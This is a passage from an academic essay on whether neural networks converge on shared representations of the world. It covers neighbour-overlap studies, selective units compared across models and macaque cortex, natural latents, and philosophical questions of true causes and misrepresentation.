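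Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, also question the evidence from neighbours. In a set of 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other vehicle, because the set contains nothing closer. When they compared DINOv2 with a language model and enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap among ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. This is still thousands of times the chance level, but it means the two models' neighbours are nearly always different. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62.

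Shi and colleagues point out that in a larger collection, the ten nearest neighbours lie closer to the original item, so at least part of the drop comes from the test requiring finer distinctions. Koepke and colleagues also found that the overlap stayed stable when they counted the nearest 1 per cent of items instead of the nearest ten. The results are compatible if vision and language models agree on broad categories but organise the members of each category differently. For example, a vision model might group cars by orientation and a language model by make.

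Longer captions increased agreement but didn't close the gap, and the gains stopped at around 100 to 250 words. Better language models may not close it either. Koepke and colleagues compared 55 models and found that the most recent ones no longer followed the original trend when ability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge. The trend partly continued on tests closer to next-word prediction.

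They conclude that the two kinds of model have overlapping *Umwelten*, a biologist's term for the perceptual worlds of different animals. This conclusion counts against a single shared representation, but the models could still be representing the same world. A car's pose and make can both be causes of a photograph, and a model may represent one more prominently than the other. Huh and colleagues had already acknowledged a limit of this kind, which is that touch conveys an object's shape but not its colour.

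### Selective units in models and monkeys

Comparisons of whole layers can't show whether networks separate the same causes, so Zhou and Klindt compared single units. Under their theorems, training can recover individual causes, either in single neurons or after a further sparse decoding step. If two systems have recovered individual causes, a unit that responds to one cause in one system should have a close counterpart in the other.

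Nobody knows the true causes of real photographs, so the researchers used selectivity as a stand-in. They gave each unit an automated interpretability score, which is high when the unit responds to one recognisable kind of input. They then found each unit's strongest correlation, positive or negative, with any unit in the other system.

In all twelve comparisons among four vision models, more selective units had closer counterparts. The pattern was weaker for three small language models, which they tested on the 100,000 most common single words in Wikipedia. They also used recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, a visual area of the brain, of two macaques that saw the same 3,200 images:

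| Neurons scored | Neurons available as matches | Correlation between selectivity and best match | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 110, in one monkey | 58, in the other | 0.158 | 0.099 |
| 58, in the other monkey | 110, in the first | 0.135 | 0.312 |

Neither correlation is significant at the 5 per cent level, and selectivity accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in how well neurons match. The samples are small, so a real but weak relationship could have gone undetected (with 58 neurons, a correlation must be at least about 0.26 to reach significance). But even a positive correlation in the monkeys wouldn't be strong evidence for shared causes. Noise in a recording makes a neuron look less selective and also weakens its correlation with every other neuron, so noise could produce a positive correlation too.

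The results for artificial networks don't have this problem, but they depend on selectivity being a good proxy for recovering a cause. A unit that responds only to pictures with many spots is selective, and it would have a counterpart in every other network that counts spots. The four vision models also had similar training data, since Zhou and Klindt describe them all as trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Their comparison supports the claim that selective features recur across networks, but it doesn't show why they recur.

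### Latents that every good model must contain

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) study convergence theoretically in *Natural Latents*, asking when the latent variable in one person's model must be a function of the latent variable in anyone else's.

Imagine two newspapers that each print last night's winning lottery number and an independently chosen crossword. Alice and Bob have different models of how the papers are produced, but they assign the same probabilities to what the papers contain. Each model has its own latent variable that fully explains the connection between the papers, meaning that the papers are independent once we know its value. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation.

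Alice's latent variable is the lottery number. It satisfies mediation, because the crosswords are unrelated. It also satisfies a condition called redundancy, because either paper alone is enough to determine it. A latent variable that meets both conditions is called a natural latent.

Any latent variable Bob chooses must determine the lottery number. Given its value, the papers are independent but still print the same number, and two independent variables can always be equal only if they are constant. The variable may also contain other information. For example, Bob could use the entire text of the first paper, including the crossword.

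The converse also holds. Bob's latent variable could be either paper itself, since the two papers are trivially independent given the full contents of one. Alice can therefore be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's only if each paper on its own determines her variable. A latent variable that satisfies mediation thus has this guarantee if and only if it is natural.

The theorem still holds approximately when there are small errors. Suppose a coin's bias is equally likely to take any value, and someone flips the coin in two batches of 1,000. Each batch nearly determines whether the other has a majority of heads, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. Any variable that makes the batches independent, such as the bias, therefore determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

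The same reasoning applies to a network that reads one newspaper and predicts the other as well as possible. Its activation must keep everything in the first paper that helps predict the second, so the papers are independent given the activation. The activation therefore determines the lottery number, whatever the network's architecture or random seed. This is the strongest case for expecting networks to share a feature, because the structure of the data guarantees that they will.

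Even here, the shared feature need not be a common cause, because a natural latent captures what the observations have in common, not how they came to have it. If the second paper copied the number from the first, the probabilities and the natural latent would be the same, but the causal structure would be different.

Natural latents also don't always exist. An exact one requires some function of one observation to always equal some function of the other. Factored space models can represent deterministic relations of this kind. If each paper independently misprinted the number one time in ten, the true number would still explain the connection between them, but you couldn't determine it with certainty from either paper alone, so the guarantee would fail. Wentworth and Lorell have an intuition, but not a theorem, that systems with limited capacity will track natural latents where they exist.

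### Is there one true set of causes?

So far we have assumed that the world has one correct list of causes for networks to find. Joshi and colleagues call this a common, often implicit, premise of causal representation learning. Without it, it is unclear which causes component-wise recovery should recover.

The best argument for the premise is that people can change some things separately. Someone can move the lamp without touching a die, but can't change the sum of their positions without moving at least one of them. The lamp and the die therefore seem better candidates for causes than the sum and difference of their positions.

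However, which properties can change separately depends on the available tools. We can describe a die's place on a table by its distances from two edges, or by its distance and direction from a corner. A tool that slides the die along an edge changes only one of the two distances, while an arm that rotates about the corner changes only the direction. Nothing about the die makes either description the true one, and with a page of prose there is even less basis for choosing one description over another.

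Statisticians have had this dispute before. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes Brian Everitt's 1984 complaint that investigators name the factors in their models and then imply that these factors exist beyond the measured variables. Everitt argued that a latent variable never contains more than the data and the model put into it, though it can be useful for expressing a theory.

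Joshi and colleagues prefer to treat identifiability as a claim about structure relative to the interactions available to an observer. Their example is a pair of iron filings, one of them magnetised. An observer can't tell them apart by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up, but can with a magnet. On this view, the "true" latent variables in a theorem are reference points for stating which distinctions someone can recover. Different sets of variables can describe the same structure, as the two descriptions of the die's place do. A representation is good enough if it preserves every distinction that the available interactions can reveal.

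This view fits the theorems well, since extra time periods and interventions shrink the equivalence class. It also supports a modest reading of convergence, in which networks trained on the same data agree because they had the same opportunities to tell things apart. But one filing was magnetised before anyone brought a magnet, which explains why the magnet later attracted the filings differently. A theory that describes only the available interactions leaves out this explanation.

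### Can a network be wrong about the world?

Error is harder for both views to explain. Landau and Keren apply a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state occurs when a system sees a dog and also, in poor light, when it sees a horse. If the state represents whatever it correlates with, it represents "dog, or horse in poor light", so it is never wrong. Comparing networks doesn't help, because another network may respond to the same horses in the same way.

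A realist can say that the state is wrong because the animal is a horse, but must first explain why the state means "dog". Landau and Keren look for that explanation in the state's function, which is what later parts of the system use it for and how learning has made that use successful. This works for the dice network because it was trained to report the total, so an output of 8 for dice that total 7 is a mistake.

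Joshi and colleagues' view can also account for ordinary mistakes. Suppose one die partly hides the other, and the network treats the hidden die as a 6 when it is a 5. The photograph doesn't distinguish the two possibilities, but someone at the table can pick up the die and look. The network is wrong when judged against a larger set of interactions than its training data provided.

The interaction-relative view runs into difficulty when no available interaction would reveal a mistake. For example, the three-state and four-state sources of the text with the random bit differ only in when they choose the bit. If nobody can inspect the source, the two accounts of it are equivalent on this view, and neither can be wrong. A realist would insist that at least one of them is wrong. Joshi and colleagues could count possible interactions as well as available ones, but which interactions are possible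 depends on what the world is like, which they wanted to avoid making assumptions about. They also write that the generating process a network has learned may differ from any "true" external one. On their view, this must mean that some interaction would expose the difference.
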